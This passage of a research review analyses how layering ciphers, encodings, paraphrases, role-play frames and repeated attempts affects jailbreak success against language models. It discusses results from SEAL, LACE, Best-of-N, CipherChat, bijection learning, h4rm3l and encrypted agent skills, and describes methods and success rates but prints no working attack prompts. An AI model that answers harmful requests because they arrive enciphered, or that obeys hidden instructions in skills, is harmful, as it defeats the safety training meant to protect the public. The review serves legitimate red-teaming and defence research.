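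The comparison is too loose to rule out a modest gain or loss per attempt. The total after 20 or 25 attempts depends on how successes are spread across requests as well as how common they are. The two arms also applied transforms to different parts of the exchange. A single transform covered both the request and the model's reply, whereas a composition covered only one of them and left the other with one transform or none. Some compositions therefore put all their layers on the reply. Still, if a typical composition had doubled the success rate of a single transform, as the best pair did for GPT-4o in the LACE experiment, the total after 25 attempts would probably have been visibly higher.

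In a preliminary test by Nguyen and colleagues, trying several ciphers separately broke far more requests than any single cipher did, without any stacking. They encoded 1,583 harmful requests in each of nine ciphers and sent them to OpenAI's o4-mini. Each cipher succeeded on between 15% and 27% of the requests, but at least one cipher succeeded on 81.3%. If the ciphers' successes had been independent of one another, that figure would have been 89%, so they overlapped only a little more than chance would produce. Some of the gain from using several ciphers may come from randomness in the model's output, since repeating the same cipher might also have broken new requests.

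### From one layer to six

Nguyen and colleagues then varied stack depth from one to six in an attack they call SEAL. They tested it on reasoning models from 2024 and 2025, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The pool of eight ciphers contained two letter substitutions, two numerical character codes, three kinds of reversal and a custom grid code. The prompt included the fictional frame and listed the decoding steps in order, so the model did not have to identify the ciphers.

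For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they report both recovery and success at the first three depths. The last column divides one by the other.

| Stack depth | Recovery rate | Attack success rate | Compliance among decoded requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 1.6% | about 2% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 53.6% | about 54% |
| 3 | 91.6% | 65.6% | about 72% |

Claude could read nearly all of the requests at each of these depths. It resisted almost all of the requests encoded with one cipher but answered more than half of those encoded with two. The increase therefore came from a change in how Claude responded to requests it could decode.

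The last column assumes that every success required decoding, as the similar calculation for GPT-4o did. It is also approximate because the recovery rates do not correspond to whole numbers of the 125 test requests, which suggests that the two rates have different denominators. Neither problem is large enough to explain the pattern. Even if all the requests that Claude failed to decode at depth three had counted as successes, compliance among the rest would still be about 62%.

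When Nguyen and colleagues chose the ciphers at random, success dropped markedly from depth four. Recovery held fairly steady up to depth three and then declined. So success rose while the models could still decode the added layers and fell once they often could not, as the two-factor model predicts.

One reason deep stacks are hard may be that models decode partly by guessing. Handa and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash enciphered sentences, some in ordinary English and some made of random characters. Their accuracy was about 23 percentage points lower on the random characters. Removing the outer layer of a stack usually exposes more ciphertext, so the model cannot use its knowledge of English to correct mistakes until the last layer.

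*StructuralSleight* (2024), an earlier attack that hides requests in unusual text layouts, shows a similar rise and fall. The paper compares the layout alone, the layout with added character-level or contextual obfuscation, and a fully obfuscated version.

| Model | Layout alone | With added obfuscation | Fully obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 37.7% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 17.5% | 96.0% | 17.9% |
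| Claude 3 Opus | 1.7% | 82.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 29.4% | 92.0% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.7% | 94.6% | 91.0% |

Attack success peaked at the middle level on all five models, though on GPT-4o it fell only slightly at the highest level. The levels differ in the kind of obfuscation as well as the amount, so they are not equivalent to one, two and three layers of encoding. The success rates do not show whether full obfuscation caused more refusals or more comprehension failures.

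### Why SEAL's depth results may overstate stacking

The 125 requests in SEAL's main experiment were unusually resistant to single ciphers. To make the test more demanding, Nguyen and colleagues started with 1,583 requests, discarded the 1,287 for which at least one cipher had jailbroken o4-mini, and chose 125 of the remaining 296. Because single ciphers had already failed on all of these requests, the selection itself pushes the attack success rate at depth one towards zero for o4-mini.

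Claude played no part in the selection, so its 1.6% at depth one is a fresh measurement. But other models often refuse requests that one model reliably refuses, so the selection probably lowered Claude's baseline too. It did not lower every model's baseline. On the same 125 requests, standard single encodings such as ROT13, Base64 and a Caesar cipher succeeded 46–54% of the time against DeepSeek-R1.

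The selection also hides any harm that stacking does to the attack. An extra layer can make a request succeed that failed under one cipher, but it can also make one fail that would have succeeded. SEAL's list excludes nearly all the requests that succeed under one cipher, at least for o4-mini. The LACE results on Gemini and the Llama models show that the losses can outweigh the gains, so the net benefit of a second layer on an ordinary list of requests could be much smaller than 52 percentage points.

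The baseline also depends on how the prompt presents the ciphertext. In another test on Claude, Nguyen and colleagues moved the enciphered request out of the fictional text and into its own block. Success at depth one rose from 1.6% to 19.8%, while recovery rose by only about one point. Layout can therefore alter compliance even when the model decodes the request almost perfectly either way. At depths two and three, success was 64.2% and 69.2%. Adding a second layer thus still raised success by 44 points, compared with 52 in the original layout.

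The fictional frame was present at every depth, so it cannot by itself explain why success rose with depth. It may still be necessary for the effect. The experiment included neither an unencoded request in the same frame nor stacked encodings without the frame. The decoding instructions also grow with every layer, so deeper stacks have longer prompts.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested LACE, another attack that layers ciphers, on the same 125 requests. It succeeded on 16.8% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 53.6% for SEAL at depth two. The attacks use different ciphers and different prompts, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the frame, but it does show that two layers can produce very different results depending on the ciphers and the prompt around them.

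#### Attempts that accumulate with depth

SEAL's highest success rates come from an adaptive version, which uses earlier failures to choose the next ciphers and lengthens the stack when shorter stacks fail. Its success rate was 80.8% on o4-mini, 84.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 84.8% on o1-mini, 85.6% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 100% on DeepSeek-R1. On Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, it was 79.2% or 100%, depending on the safety setting.

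Unlike the random version, the adaptive version kept improving up to depth six. But its results record the smallest number of ciphers that broke each request, so the total at each depth includes all requests broken at shallower depths and cannot fall as depth increases.

If stacks of every depth succeeded on 30% of requests, independently of one another, the share of requests broken at least once would still rise from 30% after depth one to 51% after depth two, 66% after depth three and 88% after depth six. The adaptive curve is therefore weak evidence that six layers work better than three. Nguyen and colleagues note that several of the hardest requests succeeded only at depth six, but those requests had also been tried more times by then, and another attempt at depth three might have succeeded.

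The random version shows the effect of depth better because its success rate can fall as layers are added. Its highest success rates were 65.6% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68.8% on o4-mini. The adaptive version scored 12 to 20 points higher, which could be due to better cipher choices, additional attempts, or both.

#### Layers that cancel out

Counting ciphers can also overstate how heavily a stack disguises the text. SEAL's pool includes a reversal of the whole text, a reversal of the letters within each word and a reversal of the order of the words. Any two of these together are equivalent to the third, and all three together restore the original:

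- Original: Feed the cat at noon
- After reversing the whole text: noon ta tac eht deeF
- After reversing the letters in each word: noon at cat the Feed
- After reversing the order of the words: Feed the cat at noon

Two of the pool's ciphers substitute letters: a Caesar cipher and one that swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. Applying both is likewise equivalent to a single letter substitution. Of the 28 possible pairs of the eight ciphers, three combine two reversals and one combines these two substitutions, so about one in seven random pairs disguises the text no more than a single cipher would.

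The model still has to follow two sets of decoding instructions for these redundant pairs, so depth in SEAL measures the number of decoding steps better than it measures how unfamiliar the text looks. If requests escape refusal because the text looks unfamiliar, the redundant pairs would lower the average at depth two, and pairs that do combine two disguises would score somewhat above 53.6%. If requests escape refusal because of the decoding work, the redundant pairs should do about as well as other pairs of similar difficulty. Reporting results separately for the redundant pairs would be an easy way to compare the two explanations.

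### Translation with character noise

In all the stacks so far, the underlying request is in English. In *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, Aswal and Jaiswal (2025) took 460 harmful English requests phrased as hypothetical scenarios, rewrote each in a mixture of Hindi and English in Latin letters, and then misspelled the sensitive words while preserving their sound. The table shows average success rates when the prompt contained no other jailbreak.

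| Model | English | Hindi–English mixture | Mixture with misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 24% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 34% | 63% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24% | 65% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 74% | 68% |

The misspellings raised success substantially on GPT-4o-mini and Llama and lowered it slightly on Gemma and Mistral. The share of non-refusals that addressed the original request helps to explain the difference. That share was 99% for GPT-4o-mini before and after the misspellings, and it fell only from 98% to 95% for Llama. It fell from 89% to 65% for Gemma and from 94% to 74% for Mistral. As in the LACE experiment, the added layer helped where the model could still understand the request.

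The experiment does not show that the combination is stronger than its parts, because Aswal and Jaiswal did not test the misspellings on purely English requests. Misspelling alone might account for most of the final success rate.

No published experiment appears to have applied a cipher to a fully translated request and compared the result with translation alone and the cipher alone. Huang explains composition with an example that goes from German to leetspeak to Morse code, but the 20 transforms in the experiment do not include translation. The effects of translation and ciphers may not simply add up, because a language that weakens a model's refusals may also be one in which the model cannot repair decoding errors by guessing the intended words.

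### One layer and two on newer models

There also appears to be no published experiment that increases stack depth step by step on models released in 2026. The closest experiment, in *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits* (Chen, Chen and Yu, 2026), compares one layer with two. It tests a different kind of attack, in which the harmful instruction comes from a skill rather than from the user. A skill is a file of reusable guidance that an AI agent loads to help with a legitimate task.

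In the one-layer version, a Caesar cipher disguises the instruction. In the two-layer version, modern encryption hides the instruction, and a Caesar cipher disguises a separate note telling the agent how to decrypt the instruction. The agent has a tool for the decryption. The two layers cover different pieces of text, unlike the stacks in LACE and SEAL. Chen and colleagues ran both versions on eight models, with 139 cases each.

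| Model | Instruction recovered: one layer → two | Attack success: one layer → two | Success among recovered: one layer → two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 25.9% → 94.2% | 11.5% → 29.5% | 44.4% → 31.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53.2% → 71.2% | 31.7% → 40.3% | 59.5% → 56.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.1% → 61.9% | 5.0% → 6.5% | 33.3% → 10.5% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 84.2% → 93.5% | 47.5% → 36.0% | 56.4% → 38.5% |
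| Gemma 4 26B | 46.8% → 26.6% | 20.9% → 7.2% | 44.6% → 27.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 60.4% → 36.0% | 20.1% → 2.2% | 33.3% → 6.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 78.4% → 38.8% | 5.8% → 4.3% | 7.3% → 11.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 55.4% → 0% | 1.4% → 0% | 2.6% → undefined |

The second layer raised attack success on three models and lowered it on five. Where it raised success, the reason was the opposite of the one in SEAL, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become much more willing to answer the requests it decoded. GPT-6 Sol recovered far more of the hidden instructions but acted on a smaller share of them. The success rate among recovered instructions fell on six of the seven models for which Chen and colleagues could calculate it.

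GPT-6 Sol attempted to decrypt something in only 33% of the one-layer cases, compared with 98% of the two-layer cases. Much of the difference in recovery rates therefore came from whether the agent tried, and the higher rates don't show that two layers were easier to decode in general. Recovery can also fall for reasons other than ability. In some two-layer runs, Qwen decoded the Caesar cipher, identified the note as a malicious instruction and stopped before decrypting the rest, and these runs count as failures to recover the instruction.

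## Experiments that combine encodings with repeated attempts or other techniques

Attackers who combine an encoding with repeated attempts or other techniques sometimes succeed on more than 90% of requests, but the encoding often accounts for only part of the gain.

### Base64 with instructions that discourage refusal

In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested three combinations on their 32 harmful requests. The first combined Base64 with plain-language instructions to open with a cheerful phrase and avoid the usual wording of a refusal. The second added a restriction on writing style. The third also asked for the answer as website content in a set format.

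| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful opening alone | 22% | 0% |
| Refusal wording ruled out | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 alone | 34% | 38% |
| First combination | 56% | 66% |
| Second combination | 69% | 84% |
| Third combination | 94% | 81% |

The two larger combinations did about as well or better on 317 further requests, succeeding on 86% and 93% of them with GPT-4 and on 89% and 87% with Claude.

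The combined attacks exploit both mismatched generalization, through Base64, and competing objectives, through the added instructions. Each combination contains only one encoding, so the rising figures don't measure the effect of stacking ciphers.

The Claude results suggest that these weaknesses reinforce each other. If an attacker had tried the three parts of the first combination separately, and each had succeeded independently of the others, at least one would have worked on about 48% of requests. The combination worked on 66% in a single prompt, or about six more requests. For GPT-4, the same calculation gives 61%, slightly above the combination's 56%.

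The experiment did not test the same instructions without Base64, which would have been a useful control. AIM, a popular role-play prompt in plain English, succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4, so an encoding was not essential on that model. AIM failed every time on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play.

Wei and colleagues also found that at least one of 28 attacks worked for each of the 32 requests on both models. An attacker who can keep trying may therefore need a variety of attacks more than a single strong prompt.

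### Thousands of small variations

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* uses repeated attempts with much weaker disguises. Each attempt scrambles letters, changes capitalisation at random and alters some characters, but leaves the text readable. The researchers sent up to 10,000 variations of each of 159 HarmBench requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when they were unaltered, 41% within 100 variations and 78% within 10,000. Within 10,000 variations, GPT-4o answered 89% and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 50%.

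Success grew with the number of attempts, n, roughly according to a power law:

−log(ASR) = a · n⁻ᵇ,

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. The two Claude figures imply that b is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in n roughly halves −log(ASR). That takes success from 41% at 100 attempts to about 63% at 1,000 and 78% at 10,000. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rates at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Biroli later found that the growth does not follow a fixed power law on medium-sized open models, which makes longer extrapolations risky.

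After 500 attempts, the variations had succeeded on 24% to 68% of requests on three models, 3.5 to 22 times as many as resending the plain request. The researchers found no link between particular alterations and the requests they worked on, so the benefit seems to come from variety itself. The main results use all three kinds of alteration together, so they cannot show whether combining them works better than using one.

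With this many attempts, even rare mistakes by the judge can inflate an attack's success rate. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, an attack that never works would still appear to succeed on 63% of requests after 1,000 attempts at each. The researchers guarded against this by reviewing flagged responses by hand. In Biroli's blind audit of 500 responses, people confirmed harm in 14% of the Qwen2.5-3B responses flagged by the judge model Granite, compared with 79% of those flagged by HarmBench's judge.

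The researchers then added a fixed prefix to the varied requests. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this was a long series of example exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. The prefix alone succeeded on 6.3% of requests. Combined with the variations, it reached 74% after 274 attempts, while the variations alone needed about 6,000 attempts to reach the same rate. Adding the prefix also raised the final success rate by 20 percentage points. Other prefixes added 12 points on GPT-4o and 27 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The gain comes from combining character changes with a different kind of technique, since the prefixes do not encode the request.

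### One encoding tried a hundred times

In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang and colleagues replaced the character changes with a stronger disguise, a code-completion task that hid the request inside the program. They used the same code prompt on every attempt, so the attempts differed only through randomness in the model's output. They tested 100 HarmBench requests, with up to 100 attempts at each.

Without a defence, the code prompt succeeded in about half of individual attempts on each of three open models, compared with 4–17% for character changes. Zhang and colleagues then added SAGE, a defence that instructs the model to assess a request before answering it.

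| Model, with SAGE | Code, one attempt | Character changes, 100 attempts | Code, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.7% | 3% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.8% | 0% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2% | 0% | 15% |

Zhang and colleagues report that the last column is 9, 12 and 68 times the sum of the other two. Repetition can explain these ratios without a powerful interaction, because they compare one attempt at the code prompt with a hundred. If every request were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the one-attempt rates would lead to totals of 99%, 83% and 20% after 100 attempts. The observed totals are lower on all three models.

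The results show that repeated attempts help only if the disguise works at least occasionally. Against SAGE, 100 attempts with character changes had almost no success. Many of the code prompt's successes were mild. On the three models, only 24, 8 and 1 of the 100 requests ever drew an answer with specific details that someone could act on.

#### Separating the encoding from the variation

The code attack uses a fixed encoded prompt, while the character attack uses many lightly altered prompts, so the two differ in both encoding and variation. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues ran a factorial experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. They added a plain prompt sent 100 times and a set of 100 paraphrases placed inside the code task. They also tested the paraphrases without the code, though not against SAGE. The table shows the number of requests, out of 100, on which each attack succeeded at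 least once.

| Encoding | Prompt across attempts | No defence | SAGE | LlamaGuard-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Same | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Character changes | Varied | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Paraphrase | Varied | 69 | – | 52 |
| Code | Same | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Code around paraphrases | Varied | 99 | 74 | 57 |

Against SAGE, most of the gain came from the encoding. With a fixed prompt, switching from plain text to code raised the total from 7 to 67. Varying the wording inside the code added another 7, which could be chance.

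LlamaGuard-3, a guard model that screens the prompt, showed the opposite pattern. Varying the wording of encoded prompts raised the total from 13 to 57, whereas encoding paraphrased prompts raised it only from 52 to 57. If a guard always gives the same result on the same prompt, resending a blocked prompt won't help, but each new wording gives the attacker another chance.

The attack in the last row of the table also stacks two transformations, a paraphrase followed by a code encoding. With no defence, it succeeded on four more requests than the better of the two alone, though there was little room to improve. Against LlamaGuard-3, it succeeded on five more. These results show little sign that the second layer made the attack much stronger.

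### A different cipher on each attempt

*MetaCipher* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses stronger encodings and varies them between attempts. It hides the harmful words in a request with one of 21 ciphers, and never stacks ciphers. If the attempt fails, it chooses another cipher, learning from whether the model refused, decoded the words wrongly or answered too vaguely.

On JailbreakBench, a list of 100 harmful requests, success rose from 43% after one attempt to 68% after ten on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 35% to 60% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For comparison, Chen and colleagues drew prompts from ten of the ciphers that Handa and colleagues had tested, four of them layered. After ten attempts, these prompts succeeded on 22% of requests for Claude and 3% for Gemini. This shows that an attack can do well without stacking, but not that single ciphers are better than layered ones, because the two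 attacks use different prompts.

Most of the benefit seems to come from having many ciphers to try. In a separate test on HarmBench, choosing the next cipher at random succeeded on 72% of requests against Falcon3-10B and 71% against InternLM2.5. The learned choices raised these rates to 83% and 78%.

The prompt around the cipher can matter even more. MetaCipher surrounds the encoded request with harmless questions on other subjects. Removing those questions lowered the success rate after ten attempts from 60% to 13% on Gemini 2.5 Pro but raised it from 68% to 72% on Claude.

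### A search for longer combinations

*h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that automatically searches for combinations of techniques. The system represents each attack as a short program made of components that rewrite text, including Base64, ciphers and translation as well as persuasive rewording and role-play.

In each round, a helper model sees 15 example programs and proposes 20 new ones. The system tries each valid proposal on five harmful requests and adds the programs that score above average to its pool of examples. In the most efficient version, the system is more likely to choose examples with high success rates for the next round.

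The search found strong attacks on all six of the 2023–24 models tested. On a common set of 50 requests, the best new program for each model beat the best existing attack by 10 to 50 percentage points and reached 94% on GPT-4o. These programs were often much less effective on other models.

Across 10,460 programs, success generally rose with the number of components. This is the broadest evidence that longer combinations do better, but it does not isolate the effect of length. The search builds new programs from earlier successes, so longer programs may do well because they inherit good components. Some components are also not encodings, so a program with four components may contain only one encoding, or none.

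The individual scores are also rough. Each is based on five requests, and when people checked a sample of the judge's verdicts, they agreed with 72% of its "harmful" verdicts. Such errors should partly average out over thousands of programs, but the effect of selection would remain. A direct test would be to remove components from a successful program one at a time and measure each version on the same requests.

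The choice of components affected how well the search worked. When Doumbouya and colleagues limited the search on GPT-4o to two general-purpose components, the average success rate of the 20 best programs stayed below 70%, even after 80 rounds. With the full set of components, the average passed 80% by the tenth round.

### Rewriting the request instead of its surface

A single transformation can also change a request much more thoroughly than a cipher. *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) compared two ways of making a harmful request look mathematical. In the deep version, a helper model rewrote the request as a problem in set theory, formal logic or quantum mechanics. In the surface version, fixed rules split the text into the terms of an equation or scattered mathematical symbols through it.

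On HarmBench, the deep rewrites succeeded on 46.3% of requests on average, the surface encodings on 11.0% and the plain requests on 10.0%. The deep rewrites were tested on eight models and the surface encodings on only four. On the four models common to both, the averages are about 56% for deep rewrites, 11% for surface encodings and 8% for plain requests, so the choice of models does not explain the gap. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the surface encodings succeeded on at most 3.1% of requests, compared with 10.7% for plain text.

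The deep and surface prompts also differed in their instructions, which may account for part of the gap. The deep prompts asked the model to solve a problem and give real-world examples, while the surface prompts asked it to decode a message and respond. The results still show that mathematical notation alone adds little. The deep rewrites were less effective on GPT-5, where they succeeded on 13–32% of requests, than on Gemini 3 Flash, where they succeeded on 59–67%.

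### When an added technique gets in the way

*StructuralSleight*, the attack that hides requests in unusual text layouts, shows that adding a second technique can cancel the benefit of the first. Its fully obfuscated version adds both a character encoding and a multi-stage task, in which the harmful request comes at the end of a series of harmless ones. The table compares that version with versions that add only the same encoding or only the multi-stage task. The layouts in each row belong to the same family but may not be identical.

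| Model | Layout and encoding | Layout and multi-stage task | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.9% | 17.3% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.6% | 94.2% | 91.0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 95.6% | 0.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.2% | 3.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.3% | 24.4% | 46.0% |

On the two Claude models and Llama, the full version's success rate is between those of its two parts. The Claude models rejected most requests that used the multi-stage task, so adding it to a successful encoding may have given them a new reason to refuse. Their lower success rate with the full version than with the encoding alone therefore need not mean that the combined prompt was too hard to understand.

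On GPT-4, the full version did better than either of its parts. The earlier comparison by level of obfuscation did not show this gain because it compared the full version's 54% with the 60% reached by the best of 24 partial versions, which used a different encoding. Combining techniques improved results for the full version's encoding, but a better encoding made the third technique unnecessary.

Bugnot and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 132 ordered pairs, which mix encodings with techniques such as role-play and fictional framing. A fictional scenario alone succeeded on 47–70% of requests, depending on the model. When the scenario followed a weaker technique, the pair often did better than that technique alone but generally worse than the scenario alone. Order also mattered, since when character obfuscation came first, the next transformation usually erased it or failed to take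 effect.

A smaller study reports a large gain from combining techniques without any encoding. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, combined a table contrasting good and bad answers, an expert persona and a request for self-assessment. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the table alone succeeded in one of seven categories of harm (14.3%), and all three techniques together succeeded in five (71.4%). The table and self-assessment without the persona also succeeded in five, so the persona added nothing measurable.

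### Which kind of compounding the results support

These experiments give little evidence that stacking encodings makes each attempt more effective. The trend in h4rm3l and GPT-4's result in StructuralSleight suggest that it does, but both mix encodings with other techniques. The paraphrased code prompts are closer to a true stack, and they succeeded on only a few more requests.

The evidence that variety helps is stronger. Small character changes and unstacked ciphers succeed on many more requests when the attacker can keep changing them, and rewording an encoded request helps it get past a guard model. The main result of *Depth, Not Breadth* fits none of the three senses because it comes from repeating one fixed prompt.

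Wei and colleagues' combinations are the clearest case of an encoding working together with a different technique. MetaCipher's harmless questions had a similar effect on Gemini but not on Claude, and the multi-stage task in StructuralSleight helped the attack on GPT-4 but weakened it on three other models. The gain from such a combination depends on whether the model already refuses one of its parts. The mathematical rewrites apply one transformation at a time and the gpt-oss-20b study uses no encoding, so neither tests stacked encodings.

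## Comparisons of weaker and stronger models

A model has to read an encoded request before answering, so an attack that fails on a weak model may work on a stronger one. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found an example in two OpenAI models announced two weeks apart. They sent the same 32 harmful requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, encoding the request, the answer or both in Base64.

| Part in Base64 | GPT-3.5 Turbo: complied / refused / unclear | GPT-4: complied / refused / unclear |
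|---|---|---|
| Request and answer | 3% / 6% / 91% | 34% / 66% / 0% |
| Request only | 0% / 53% / 47% | 9% / 88% / 3% |
| Answer only | 0% / 9% / 91% | 6% / 94% / 0% |

The gap in the first row seems to come almost entirely from comprehension. GPT-3.5 gave a clear response to only three requests and complied with one, while GPT-4 gave a clear response to all 32 and complied with 11. Each model therefore complied in about a third of its clear responses. Three responses are too few to establish a rate, but nothing here suggests that GPT-4 was less likely to refuse requests it understood.

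GPT-3.5 had trouble writing Base64 as well as reading it. Its responses were unclear just as often when the request was in plain English and only the answer had to be in Base64. Its trouble with writing may have protected it as much as its trouble with reading.

### Ciphers accompanied by harmful examples

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, compared slightly later versions of the same two models on a wider range of ciphers. Their attack, CipherChat, tells the model that it is a cipher expert, explains the cipher and gives three enciphered examples of harmful answers. They tested 199 requests in each of 11 categories, in Chinese and English. The most effective English cipher, which replaces letters with their ASCII codes, drew unsafe responses 23.7% of the time from GPT-3.5 and 72.1% from GPT-4. The figures for the most effective Chinese cipher were 17.4%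 and 45.2%.

In the crime category, annotators also checked 50 responses per cipher, counting a response as valid if it was natural and relevant to the request. Refusals could pass this check, so it gives a rough measure of comprehension. GPT-3.5 produced no valid responses in Morse code or a Caesar cipher, whereas 86% of GPT-4's responses were valid in Morse code and 94% in the Caesar cipher. The table shows four ciphers that both models could use at least some of the time. The last column divides the unsafe share by the valid share.

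| Cipher, crime category | Valid: GPT-3.5 → GPT-4 | Unsafe: GPT-3.5 → GPT-4 | Unsafe among valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII, English | 48% → 100% | 37.2% → 68.3% | about 78% → 68% |
| UTF, Chinese | 52% → 98% | 39.2% → 46.2% | about 75% → 47% |
| Unicode, Chinese | 72% → 98% | 26.6% → 10.7% | about 37% → 11% |
| SelfCipher, English | 100% → 96% | 38.2% → 70.9% | about 38% → 74% |

With the three real ciphers, GPT-4 was no more likely than GPT-3.5 to respond unsafely once it understood the prompt, and in Chinese it was much less likely. This comparison is approximate because it divides two rates from different samples, and some unsafe responses may have been invalid. The finding may also not hold outside the crime category. Across all categories, the unsafe share for ASCII tripled from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, more than a doubling of comprehension would explain.

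Unlike the other methods, SelfCipher contains no cipher. Its prompt presents the conversation as being in code, but the request and the examples are in ordinary language. Both models could read it, so better decoding cannot explain why GPT-4 gave nearly twice as many unsafe responses. GPT-4 may have been better at playing the role and copying the harmful examples. When Yuan and colleagues gave the examples without mentioning ciphers, only 1% of GPT-4's responses were unsafe, so the role seems to matter. Some of the increase in the other rows may have the same cause.

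### A cipher with adjustable difficulty

Standard ciphers are a crude way to compare models, because a model either learned Base64 in pretraining or did not. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem with bijection learning, which uses a new random code for each attempt. They teach the model the code with an explanation and worked translations, then give it a harmful request written in that code. They decode the reply, correct small spelling errors with GPT-4o-mini, and have people check every reply that an automated judge marks as unsafe.

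No model could have memorised these codes, and the experimenter can adjust their difficulty in small steps. Attack success rises and then falls as the codes get harder, so Huang and colleagues chose a separate difficulty setting for each of the five models. They tested the models on 320 HarmBench requests. For comparison, they also tried 11 older encodings, including Base64, ROT13 and Morse code, and counted a request as broken if any of the 11 worked.

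| Model | Letters become | Letters changed | Attempts | Success | Any of 11 older encodings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | letters | 12 | 20 | 82.1% | 39.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | two-digit numbers | 16 | 20 | 78.1% | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | two-digit numbers | 16 | 20 | 86.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | letters | 8 | 36 | 64.1% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | letters | 8 | 40 | 59.1% | 28.1% |

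The two larger Claude models needed harder codes than Haiku, but the two GPT models used the same setting. To save money, Huang and colleagues searched the settings thoroughly only on the cheaper models, so a harder code might have worked better on GPT-4o.

The 86.3% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet depends heavily on repetition. Six attempts per request gave 73.8%, and a single attempt gave less than half the final rate. With the same number of attempts, the rate on the much weaker Haiku was only about four percentage points lower. The attack succeeded less often on Opus than on Haiku, and less often on GPT-4o than on GPT-4o-mini, even though GPT-4o was given a few more attempts. The success rates in this table therefore do not rise consistently with capability.

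#### Attack success against MMLU score

The main evidence that stronger models are more vulnerable comes from a second analysis, which relates attack success to each model's accuracy on MMLU questions written in the same kinds of encoding.

For each setting, Huang and colleagues plotted the model's MMLU score in that code against attack success, defined as breaking any of 35 HarmBench requests within six attempts. For most models, as the codes get easier, attack success first rises with the MMLU score because the model recovers enough ability to write a coherent harmful answer. Attack success then falls while the MMLU score keeps rising, because the text is now close to plain English and the model refuses more often.

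Within a model family, the curve of attack success rate against MMLU score peaked at a higher success rate and a higher MMLU score for the more capable model. Huang and colleagues conclude that the attack becomes more effective with scale. They add that a more capable model can also put more knowledge into its harmful answers, so the same success rate may represent greater harm.

The curves are less precise than this conclusion suggests. Each request accounts for almost three percentage points, and the peaks come from quadratic curves fitted to scattered points. The GPT-4o result also conflicts with the larger test, where that model was slightly more resistant than GPT-4o-mini. A peak at a higher MMLU score does not necessarily mean that the best code was harder, because a stronger model scores higher in any given code.

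Attacks on the Gemini models succeeded more often as the codes became easier, with no turning point. This fits the two-factor model if Gemini rarely refused requests even in the easiest codes, since harder codes would then reduce comprehension without preventing many refusals. The best difficulty for an attacker therefore depends on both how well a model decodes and how reliably it refuses encoded requests.

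Some codes were too hard for every model. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet could no longer answer questions when a code replaced all 26 letters with four- or five-digit numbers. Huang and colleagues expect future models to learn such codes, which would give attackers new ways to disguise requests. If the attack works because of gaps in safety training rather than because it overloads the model, developers could counter these codes without waiting for models with more capacity.

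### One model with reasoning on and off

Models differ in size, training data and safety training. Nguyen and colleagues removed most of these differences by testing one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on and off, using stacks of one to six ciphers.

Without reasoning, attack success peaked at two ciphers. With reasoning, it peaked at three and reached a higher maximum, above 65%. With two or more ciphers, success was always higher with reasoning than without. With a single cipher, reasoning may have helped the model resist the attack.

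The two-factor model predicts a shift to a deeper peak for a better decoder. The higher success rates are harder to explain, because reasoning lets a model write out the hidden request before it answers, which should make refusal easier. Perhaps reasoning helped the model decode enough additional requests to outweigh the extra refusals. It may also have led the model to finish a long puzzle whose last step was the harmful answer. Comparing how often the model complied with requests it had decoded in the two modes would help to separate these possibilities.

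This is the best-controlled comparison of ability on stacked ciphers, but it covers only one model and 125 requests for which single ciphers had already failed on o4-mini. Reasoning also adds computation when the model answers, which differs from training a larger model, because a larger model might recognise harm better without more steps.

### Success among requests the model understood

Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues labelled comprehension and compliance separately on eight models in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024). They disguised harmful requests by word substitution and sometimes asked for the answer in a Caesar cipher. They sent each request both as one prompt and in pieces over a conversation, and labelled 382 cases by hand.

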